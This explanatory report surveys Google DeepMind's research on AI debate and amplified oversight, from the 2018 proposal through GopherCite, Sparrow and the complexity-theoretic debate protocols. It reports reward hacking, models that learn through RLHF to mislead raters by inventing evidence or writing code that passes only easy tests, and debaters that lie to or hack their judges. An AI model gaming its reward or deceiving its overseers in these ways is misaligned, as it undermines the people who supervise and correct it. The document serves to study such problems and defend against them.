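# Google DeepMind's research on AI debate and amplified oversight, 2022 to 2026

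## What is AI debate, and what problem was it meant to solve?

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot reliably judge alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the system that convinces the judge earns the reward. The aim is to keep human judgement useful for training once AI systems know more than the people rating them. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2018, and Google DeepMind has since produced much of the theory and many of the experiments on it.

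Developers already train AI on human judgement. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. People can't write a reward formula for most of what they want, so in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements instead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a person watching pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choosing whichever looked more like a backflip. The algorithm worked out the reward function that best explained those choices and trained the robot on it. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With language models, raters compare written answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to score well on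 those predictions.

RLHF depends on raters being able to judge how well a task was done. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the rater to be grasping it. Because the researchers noticed this, they could correct it by adding lines to the image that made depth visible.

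Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. The system earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They also asked when an imperfect stand-in for the true reward is safe to optimise, meaning that a higher score on the stand-in can never mean worse true performance. They found that, across all possible strategies, this holds only if either the stand-in or the true reward is constant, meaning that it rewards everything equally.

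Language models can also learn to mislead the people judging them, as the robot hand did. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to grade output from before and after the training. In one version of the reading task, which used a reward model trained on general chat preferences, people approved answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, though the answers were hardly more often correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after. The trained models had picked up habits such as inventing supporting evidence and writing faulty programs that still passed the simple tests a rater would think to run.

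The markers had three minutes per answer, for passages of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). For the programs, the training reward checked only the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried rater. A patient expert would have caught more, but some work would take even a patient expert impractically long to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long, where even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a single draft.

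The general problem is called scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for cases where a correct judgement exists but is impractical to obtain often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Debate addresses this harder version. The contract example suggests how it could help, since a lawyer who cannot check thousands of pages can still check a few lines if something points to the right ones.

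### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what a human supervisor can do. If a person can do the task, a model can imitate the person. If a person can only recognise a good result, RLHF still works. On harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so a system trained to point out flaws would help. But a claimed flaw can itself be mistaken, and so can the objection to it. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed having two competing agents argue back and forth until the person has enough information to decide.

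The simplest version of the game has two agents and a human judge. Both agents see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but rejected this because two agents that can win together could agree on a consistent set of lies.

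Neither agent has to lie, because each picks its own answer and both may pick the same one. (Many later experiments changed this by assigning one debater the wrong answer.) An agent can also win by arguing that the question is too hard to settle, if it can defend this claim against an opponent who disagrees. The judge should penalise misleading statements once the other side exposes them, and one exposed flaw is enough, however many other points the agent made. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study, argues that if the judge always votes against a debater caught in a lie, and lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters should never lie.

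The agents would learn by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against a copy of itself. DeepMind's Go programs had recently become superhuman this way. Self-play gives each agent an opponent of about equal strength, so each has to improve as the other does. Irving and colleagues also compared the judge to a Go novice, who cannot tell whether a champion's move was good but can count the score after two equally strong players finish the game. Because human judges are slow and expensive, they expected a model trained on human verdicts to decide most of the debates.

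Their worked example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Alice loses if she has no answer to that.

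Twice in this exchange, the judge might have felt sure of the answer without knowing a relevant fact, first about the passport problem and then about the expedited service. Each time, nothing in the transcript so far showed that anything was missing. The losing agent gains by supplying the missing fact, so the debate continues until that agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

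Irving and colleagues intended the exchange to leave out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, such as the beaches or the weather in February. All the possible points and replies form a huge branching tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If Alice had a stronger objection than the passport, she should have used it, so her defeat is evidence that the other paths would not have gone better for her. For the same reason, an agent who changes its answer midway ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") should lose, since the switch concedes that Bali beat Alaska. Under idealised assumptions, which the complexity-theory results make precise, short debates of this kind could settle questions far beyond what the judge could check directly.

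### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope training will end with both agents telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since neither could do better by switching to a lie. They present the claim as something to test, and expect that whether it holds will vary with the setting.

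The intuitive case for debate is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people see a photograph and a third, who cannot see it, must decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. The honest player marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar says that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. But a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is none there. Each player may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked, and the honest player keeps narrowing the dispute until one pixel settles it. In informal play, honest players usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up essay, cautions against reading much into this, because people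 are bad at inventing details quickly. A judge could expose the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and that might not work on an AI.

The claim could fail because of the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater trained to win will learn to exploit this. The 2019 essay says debate extends what a judge can evaluate if the judge follows arguments and changes their mind when shown a bias, but makes a weak judge's faults worse. There may be a threshold of ability between these outcomes, and nobody knew whether people were above it. The essay also reports an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a lay judge picked the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never corrected the mistake because they couldn't tell what the judge was thinking.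 A second debate fixed this problem by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

Debate doesn't help when the judge has no way to check what the debaters say. For example, if two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge can never see it, no argument about heads or tails will help. Debate may also work badly for questions that require weighing many pieces of weak evidence together, because it focuses on a single point. Finally, a false argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can find, so the honest debater can't show it to the judge.

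Even with a good judge, training might not reach honest play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and then start losing to an agent that has gone back to lying. They also address the worry that rewarding an AI for being convincing could train it to deceive. They answer that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach an agent to fool its reward function, and that debate at least has an opponent to point out the flaws. This reply holds only to the extent that the opponent can make its case to the judge, so it depends on the central claim.

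### The pixel experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the two debaters saw the whole image. The debaters' advantage in knowledge stood in for one in intelligence.

The researchers first trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then stopped training it. In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other, the liar, argued for a false one. The players took turns revealing pixels until they reached the pixel limit, and a player won if the judge then rated their digit more likely than their opponent's. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image,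 and the researchers counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

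Debate outperformed random pixels in every version, and much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one false answer. The lies that still worked mostly involved particular digits, with a 5 easily passed off as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented the honest player from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

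These figures are very little evidence about debate in language. The dishonest player could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to reveal, while a debater using language can also make false statements. The judge had no prior opinions about the matter in dispute and could not misunderstand the question. The debaters were not trained. They chose each move by searching through 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, which approximates perfect play, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained debaters would play as well. The comparison was with randomly selected pixels, so part of the gain may have come from having an informed player pick half of the pixels, with or without an opponent.

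### Training a model or checking an answer

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. The agents argue, and the judge's verdicts shape the model. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate or a judge. If this has worked, it answers honestly because dishonest answers lost debates during training.

Researchers can also run debates without training the debaters. In these inference-only experiments, two copies of an existing model argue about a particular answer, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The experiments can show whether a transcript helps a judge get more answers right. They provide little evidence about what happens when a model has practised against the same judge thousands of times and has had many chances to learn which arguments mislead that judge.

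The safety argument depends on using debate to train the model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, describe how debate training could put an upper limit on the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned. Their argument assumes that the human verdicts are good enough, that the game does not reward false arguments whose flaws can't be found, and that the model does not deliberately avoid some strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They do not think a developer could make a strong safety case this way yet.

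Training also gives the debaters their best opportunity to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Google DeepMind model to debate. They found that the main benefit of debate appeared during training, so researchers cannot observe it in studies that use debate only at inference. They also concluded that, without restrictions on the debaters, training would probably end with them hacking the judge.

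## What did DeepMind commit to in 2022?

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind said publicly that they were working towards debate, but they set no date and announced no debate experiment. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate proposal, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI and led the Scalable Alignment Team. Its job was to make capable AI systems do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what they want. A sister group, the Alignment Team, studied how to prevent an AI from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes.

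Shah and Irving (2022) described the plan in a recruitment notice published in May, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. They summed up the Scalable Alignment team's approach as making AI critique itself. They worried that human raters would miss subtle errors, so they wanted to give raters help from experts and from AI systems that cite evidence and argue against themselves when they are wrong. They also wanted a model's explanations to match its real reasoning, because otherwise the explanations could be justifications invented after the decision. To catch rare failures, they planned to use red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find faults that ordinary use does not reveal.

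The plan included debate as an example of how to help the rater. Shah and Irving expected the eventual method to differ from pure debate in many ways, and thought the idea was best understood as "agents should critique themselves". Many procedures fit that description, including cross-examination, in which one agent questions the other about what it would have said at other points. Shah and Irving described the team's recent safety papers as steps towards this broader idea and said the team would "continue to build out towards debate and generalizations". Because the goal was so broad, the plan could continue even if the 2018 form of debate failed.

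Irving described his progress in more detail that July, when Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, asked what had happened to debate. He said he was still building up to it. He had done unpublished work on parts of the system but had not yet built the whole thing, with long debates over many rounds. He thought most of the major uncertainties remained, including whether it would work. He was fairly confident that future models would critique themselves, but less sure about everything around that.

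Irving had also come to think that the human judge had to talk as well as listen. He expected this to follow mostly from the reward for winning, which gives a debater a reason to ask the judge who is ahead and to change its argument if the answer is unexpected. Filan objected that debaters who learn more about the judge might become better at manipulating them. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a malicious debater if the only thing limiting it was a poor understanding of people. He wanted the game itself to make honesty the winning strategy.

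### GopherCite: facts a judge can check

Irving described a debate as a tree of arguments that ends in checkable facts, which he called its leaves. If the leaves can only be facts that everybody knows, debates can settle very little, so he wanted models that could bring in outside evidence. This was one reason for building GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (March 2022).

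GopherCite used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The system sent a question to Google Search and gave the model text from the pages it found. The model then wrote an answer followed by a quotation, which the software restricted to word-for-word text from the source. Raters judged whether the answer was a reasonable reply to the question ("plausible") and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true ("supported"). They also chose the better answer in pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many candidate answers.

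On 115 factual questions from a standard test set, raters found the answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported 80% of the time. Reference answers prepared by people scored 83.5%, a gap well within the margin of error for so few questions. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, GopherCite scored 67%. When the researchers let it decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores rose to 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the explanatory ones. The version with the best factual score was trained only to imitate approved answers, with the reward model choosing among 64 attempts. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8% with the same number of attempts.

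Raters were judging whether answers were supported, which is different from whether they were true. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

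Menick and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy for some of these weaknesses. A real quotation can still mislead, for instance if it comes from a study that other researchers failed to replicate. A second agent rewarded for finding evidence against the claim could quote the failed replications. An opponent could also help with claims that no short quotation can prove. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupation, but a judge could accept the claim if a motivated opponent found no counterexample. Menick and colleagues thought statistical claims, such as how many Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam", would need a stronger method.

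GopherCite had one model, one quotation and no opponent, so it tested none of this. It did add a kind of evidence that a debater can select but can't fake, like a pixel in the 2018 image game.

### Sparrow: conversation as a way to supervise

In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues introduced Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built it from Chinchilla, a smaller but stronger successor to Gopher, and trained it to answer questions in conversation, quoting evidence where useful. They divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice.

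People supplied data through two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. In the other, they received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model to predict preferences and another to predict broken rules, and used both in reinforcement learning. In the final tests, when Sparrow gave evidence with an answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

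The 8% is an average, and Sparrow did no better than earlier versions on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice, for which the team had collected less data. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias. Raters looking at single replies could not have noticed this, because the bias shows up only across many replies.

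The more useful result for supervision was that raters agreed with each other more when asked about specific harms than when asked whether a conversation was harmful in general. Their agreement was 0.53 for specific harms and 0.37 for the general question, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Asking narrower questions made their judgements more consistent without any help from an AI. In debate, the debaters are supposed to narrow the questions.

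Glaese and colleagues wrote that they chose dialogue partly to gain experience and infrastructure for supervising AI through dialogue. To illustrate why this might be needed, they described their own discussion of one of Sparrow's answers. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow answered that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had only assumed the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first agreed. Someone else then noticed that Sparrow had not made clear that it has no gender.

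The researchers thought subtle cases need several rounds of correction like this, and that capable AI systems could supply the corrections. They described debate as the adversarial form of this exchange, and thought supervision would also need people and AI systems to work out together what each side means. They called the early evidence mixed. Saunders and colleagues had found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, but Parrish and colleagues found that people answered no more accurately after seeing explanations.

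During training, Sparrow played both the user and the assistant, but the two roles were not opponents. The team's red-teaming work was closer to a contest, with one language model writing questions intended to make another misbehave. Irving told Filan that this was a very primitive example of the self-play in debate, because only the attacker learned.

### How large was the bet on debate?

In March 2023 the alignment team published slides from a talk on its strategy. The team expected human-level AI to come from large models fine-tuned with RLHF. It thought a dangerous, power-seeking system would most likely emerge during that fine-tuning, partly because of flaws in what the training rewards. Better supervision could reduce those flaws.

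The team separated work on building aligned models from work on detecting dangerous ones. It listed "Scalable oversight (Sparrow, debate)" in the first category, under outer alignment, which means designing training to reward what people actually want. It described scalable oversight as one of three particularly big bets, along with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

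Debate was not among the projects listed for Irving's team, which were Sparrow, red-teaming and process-based feedback (rating the steps of a model's work as well as its result). The slides carried a disclaimer that they gave the alignment team's views, were not officially endorsed by DeepMind, and were not a detailed or complete plan. The team later changed the title because some readers had taken the slides as a complete account of its views on the subject.

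However, DeepMind's undated job advertisement *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* lists debate, along with learning from human preferences and citing evidence, as a technique for fine-tuning language models. This may refer to the unpublished pieces that Irving mentioned, but neither GopherCite nor Sparrow was trained to debate.

DeepMind's researchers had committed themselves fairly clearly to scalable oversight. The head of one team intended to build a debate method, but no one had published a test that would show whether it had succeeded. Google DeepMind did not set out where debate fitted within what it by then called amplified oversight until its 2025 safety document.

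### What the plan hoped for

One of the hopes behind the team's strategy was that safety techniques would not need to withstand a misaligned superintelligence. The team pictured training as a path through possible models, some safe and some catastrophic, and wanted to redirect the path before it reached a catastrophic one. On this view, a debate judge would have to reward honesty well enough and early enough to keep training from producing a hostile superhuman debater, but would not have to resist one that already existed.

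The team also hoped that the worst outcomes occur when an AI "knows" it is doing something people don't want. This would help debate, because a debater can expose only what it knows. Irving said in the interview with Filan that his own work mostly relied on a related assumption, that models would make a rough attempt to explain themselves. He studied how to get the most from those explanations and largely left to others the problem of whether models would ignore the game and deceive everyone, though he thought both problems needed solving.

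Another hope was that developers have the advantage during training, since they can restart it, choose the data and inspect the model. They could also test a safety technique by training a model against it and checking whether the model learns to get around it by deception. For debate, they would train debaters against a judge and check whether the debaters learn to fool the judge. In the discussion below the slides, one reader objected that a misaligned model has to win only once. Another replied that people, too, might need to build only one aligned system capable of ending the danger.

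Irving also accepted the objection that this research could speed up AI development, because a method that gets good behaviour out of weak human judgement also makes AI systems more capable. He still defended the work, arguing that people need to keep up with what their systems are doing.

### The people and what became of the team

Irving and Nat McAleese supervised GopherCite, and Sparrow with Lisa Anne Hendricks. Irving left before the team published its first experiments with debating language models. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and officially started in April 2024. The institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), announced the appointment in *AI Safety Institute* on 5 February 2024 and described Irving as best known for debate.

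In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that work on coordination was important and had too few resources. He also told TIME, in its article *Geoffrey Irving*, that AI companies cannot easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they want to. He became chief scientist at AISI, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and continued to work on debate there, including on the 2025 safety case. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of Sequent, an alignment research nonprofit. Sequent is now called Resolution, and its founders include Irving and Jacob Pfau, his co-author on the safety case, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.

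DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary from 2024, reports that the safety teams grew by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year. In the discussion below it, a team member put their size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. Rohin Shah, who had led the Alignment Team, is now head of AGI Safety and Alignment, according to Wiblin's introduction in a podcast interview. Kenton, whose 2021 paper on aligning language models was listed in the hiring post as Scalable Alignment work, is the first author of the 2026 study in which a DeepMind model was trained to debate.

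## Can an honest debater win with limited computing power?

In theory, an honest debater with limited computing power can win if a patient person could have checked its whole argument step by step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a Google DeepMind paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proved this in November 2023. The 2018 theory of debate had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which left open whether any real AI system could play the honest strategy.

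### What the 2018 theory proved

Irving and colleagues based their theory on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They modeled the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough limit on what is practical. Irving and colleagues then asked which questions such a judge could settle with different amounts of help.

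A judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI may offer an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle the questions in NP, where a correct answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. Letting a second AI reply extends the range further, as does each extra turn. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is only a few lines long, because theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a question about who wins a game of alternating moves.

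One example is counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit. Alice, the first debater, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, picks out a wrong half. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until only one number is left. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way and finally tests whether that number is prime.

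This is easy for the judge but not for the debaters. To answer honestly, Alice has to know how many primes there are up to the limit. The best exact method that Irving and colleagues cited takes about 2^(n/2) steps for a limit n binary digits long. For 200 binary digits, that is about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could carry out. Bob has to do similar work to catch a wrong count. The theorem assumes that both can do it. Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies, and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

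Real debaters have limited computing power, and the honest one might not have enough to find the winning strategy. A plausible falsehood could also take little computation to construct and a lot to refute, so the limits would favour the liar. The central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, would then be false even with a perfect judge.

### What counts as an efficient debate

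Brown-Cohen and colleagues split the judge into two parts, a verifier and an oracle. The verifier is a simple procedure that reads parts of the debate and announces the result. The oracle represents human judgement, though it can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Anyone can ask the oracle a yes-or-no question and get an answer in one step, but nobody can see how the answer was produced.

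Alice and Bob can also consult the oracle, but they do so by predicting what a person would say, based on what they learned about people in training. When the verifier consults it, a human rater has to answer. Only the verifier's questions take human time, so if their number stays fixed, developers can train the debaters on longer tasks without needing more human answers per task.

In this theory, a question is a set of instructions that ends in yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob argues for no. Five quantities describe a debate protocol:

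- **Debater time** is the number of steps an honest debater needs.
- **Verifier time** is the number of steps the verifier needs.
- **Oracle queries** are the questions that the verifier puts to human judgement.
- **Completeness** applies when the true answer is yes and Alice is honest. It is the lowest probability that the verifier decides for yes, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness** applies when the true answer is no and Bob is honest. It is the highest probability that the verifier wrongly decides for yes, whatever Alice does.

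Completeness must be above one half and soundness below it. In a perfect protocol, completeness is 1 and soundness is 0, so the honest debater always wins. A debate is doubly efficient if honest debaters need only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. The number of oracle queries the verifier makes must also grow more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally stay constant. The name comes from earlier research on checking work delegated to an untrusted computer.

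The time limit applies only to the honest debater, who must win even if the dishonest one uses unlimited computing power. This turns the central claim of 2018 into a mathematical requirement for debate protocols.

In the 2018 proposal, the model answers on its own after training, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate running, without human judges. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

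### Why a single AI is not enough

Theorists already knew how a weak verifier could check the work of one powerful, untrusted machine. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can settle any PSPACE problem in polynomial time by questioning a single machine, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The PCP theorem lets a verifier test a suitably encoded proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits. These results seem to make the second debater unnecessary.

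However, the methods behind the classical theorems require access to the inside of the computation. Shamir's method rewrites the question as equations in a different number system, then tests them at random points, where a false claim is likely to show up. Nobody can rewrite a human rater's judgment in this way. A rater can say whether a study is flawed, but most of the points in the new number system don't correspond to any question a rater could answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classical theorems are false for computations that consult a black box, or "oracle". Theorists say that these results don't "relativise", meaning that they can fail when everyone involved has access to the same oracle.

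*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a computation whose result depends on every answer in a long list of oracle answers. If a machine misreports one answer, a verifier working with that machine alone would have to check the whole list to find the error. A second debater who knows the answers can point to the false one, so the verifier has to check only that answer. The paper also shows that a single machine can be enough in special cases, such as when a few wrong answers would not change the result. The 2018 theorem relativises because the two players can take turns in the same way when the judge consults an oracle.

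### Finding one bad step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocols with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of existing studies:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
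3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that step calls the oracle. An AI could carry out the plan by predicting what an expert would say about each study. But to trust the result, someone would have to check every prediction, which would take about as much expert time as doing the work by hand.

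The first protocol uses repeated halving, as in the prime-counting example. Alice claims that the computation ends in yes. She gives a snapshot of its entire memory at the halfway point, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after it. Alice then gives a snapshot from the middle of the disputed half, and they continue this way until only one step is in dispute. The verifier checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

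Suppose the computation has 1,000,000 steps. One round reduces the dispute to 500,000 steps and a second to 250,000. After 10 rounds fewer than 1,000 steps remain, and after 20 rounds only one remains, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of the two halves of the disputed stretch must contain an error, whatever snapshots she chooses. Bob can find which one by running the computation himself. If Alice is honest, both halves are correct, so Bob ends up disputing a correct step and loses. Each honest debater does roughly as much work as running the computation once, plus some bookkeeping.

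The snapshots are a drawback because the verifier has to check that each one is valid, and a snapshot might contain the notes on every study so far. A second protocol avoids this with cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019 and described in *Writeup*. A participant can question fresh copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the exchange. This makes lying harder because the copies have to agree without knowing what the others said. Fresh copies of a language model are simple to create by deleting the earlier messages from the text it receives. The verifier may also read only selected parts of the debate.

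In the resulting protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation. Bob points to one step he says is wrong and the earlier parts it depends on. The verifier reads only those parts and checks whether the step follows from them, again asking a person at most one question. In the meta-analysis, Alice would list her decision on every study, Bob would pick one, and a person would judge only that study. The verifier's work no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses.

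In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay about this work, Brown-Cohen and Irving give a historical example of the kind of flaw Bob would look for. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not notice. An opponent with as much legal skill as Moses could have pointed out those phrases.

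Unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar in this protocol, because a transcript that leads to a wrong answer must contain a false step. Bob can find that step by doing the computation himself and comparing his steps with the transcript. This only works if Bob can do the computation and a person can judge each of its steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, later measured the judge's effort in bits read. In their protocol, Alice writes out the result of each of a computation's m elementary operations. Reading Bob's pointer to one of them takes log2(m) bits, and checking that operation takes three more, one for its output and two for its inputs. They estimate that a question with a million-bit input would require the judge to read only about 20 bits, whatever the difficulty of the problem, but that is the minimum for any question that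 depends on every bit of such an input. By their own formula, a computation with a million operations would need 23 bits, and one with a trillion would need 43. These numbers are still tiny, but the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether it holds for limited ones.

### What if people disagree?

The halving and cross-examination protocols assume that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. Real raters disagree, so the third protocol uses an oracle that returns yes with some probability. This makes lying easier. If half of all raters would call a study flawed, Alice can report either answer and claim that she happened to get it. By doing this at many steps, she could steer the computation to a conclusion it would almost never reach by chance, though no single step would look suspicious. Irving and colleagues noticed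 this problem in 2018 and left it open.

The 2023 protocol makes Alice state a probability at each step and prevents either debater from choosing the outcome. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another.
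3. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
4. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, they record a yes. Otherwise they record a no.
5. Bob either accepts the round or stops the debate because he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

The result in step 3 is random if one debater picks their number at random and the other picks theirs without seeing it, so one honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair.

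If Bob stops the debate, the verifier asks the oracle the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides the debate, and nobody consults a human rater.

In the meta-analysis, Alice might leave out a study and say there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

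Alice's probabilities can never be perfectly accurate, and small errors might add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Lipschitz condition to limit how much such errors can affect the final answer. If no human-judgement probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than a number K times that amount. When K is 1, the final probability changes no more than the largest change in any single judgement's probability.

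K can be much larger for some ordinary plans. For example, a plan that ends in yes only if 100 separate judgements are all yes has a K of 100, one for each judgement. The plan always ends in yes if each judgement is certain to be yes, but only about 37% of the time if each probability falls to 99%. A drop of one percentage point in each judgement therefore lowers the result by about 63 points, and smaller changes are magnified by a factor closer to 100.

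For computations that satisfy the condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. An honest debater therefore wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the computation, which needs to give the right answer only two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable. By the usual formula for majority votes, going from 60% to 99% would take roughly 130 debates.

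### How large is a constant number of judgements?

The number of human judgements in this protocol grows with K² and doesn't depend on the number of steps in the computation. If K is fixed, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues present as the most interesting case, the number of judgements is constant. However, a constant in complexity theory can be any size, and the constants in their proof are large.

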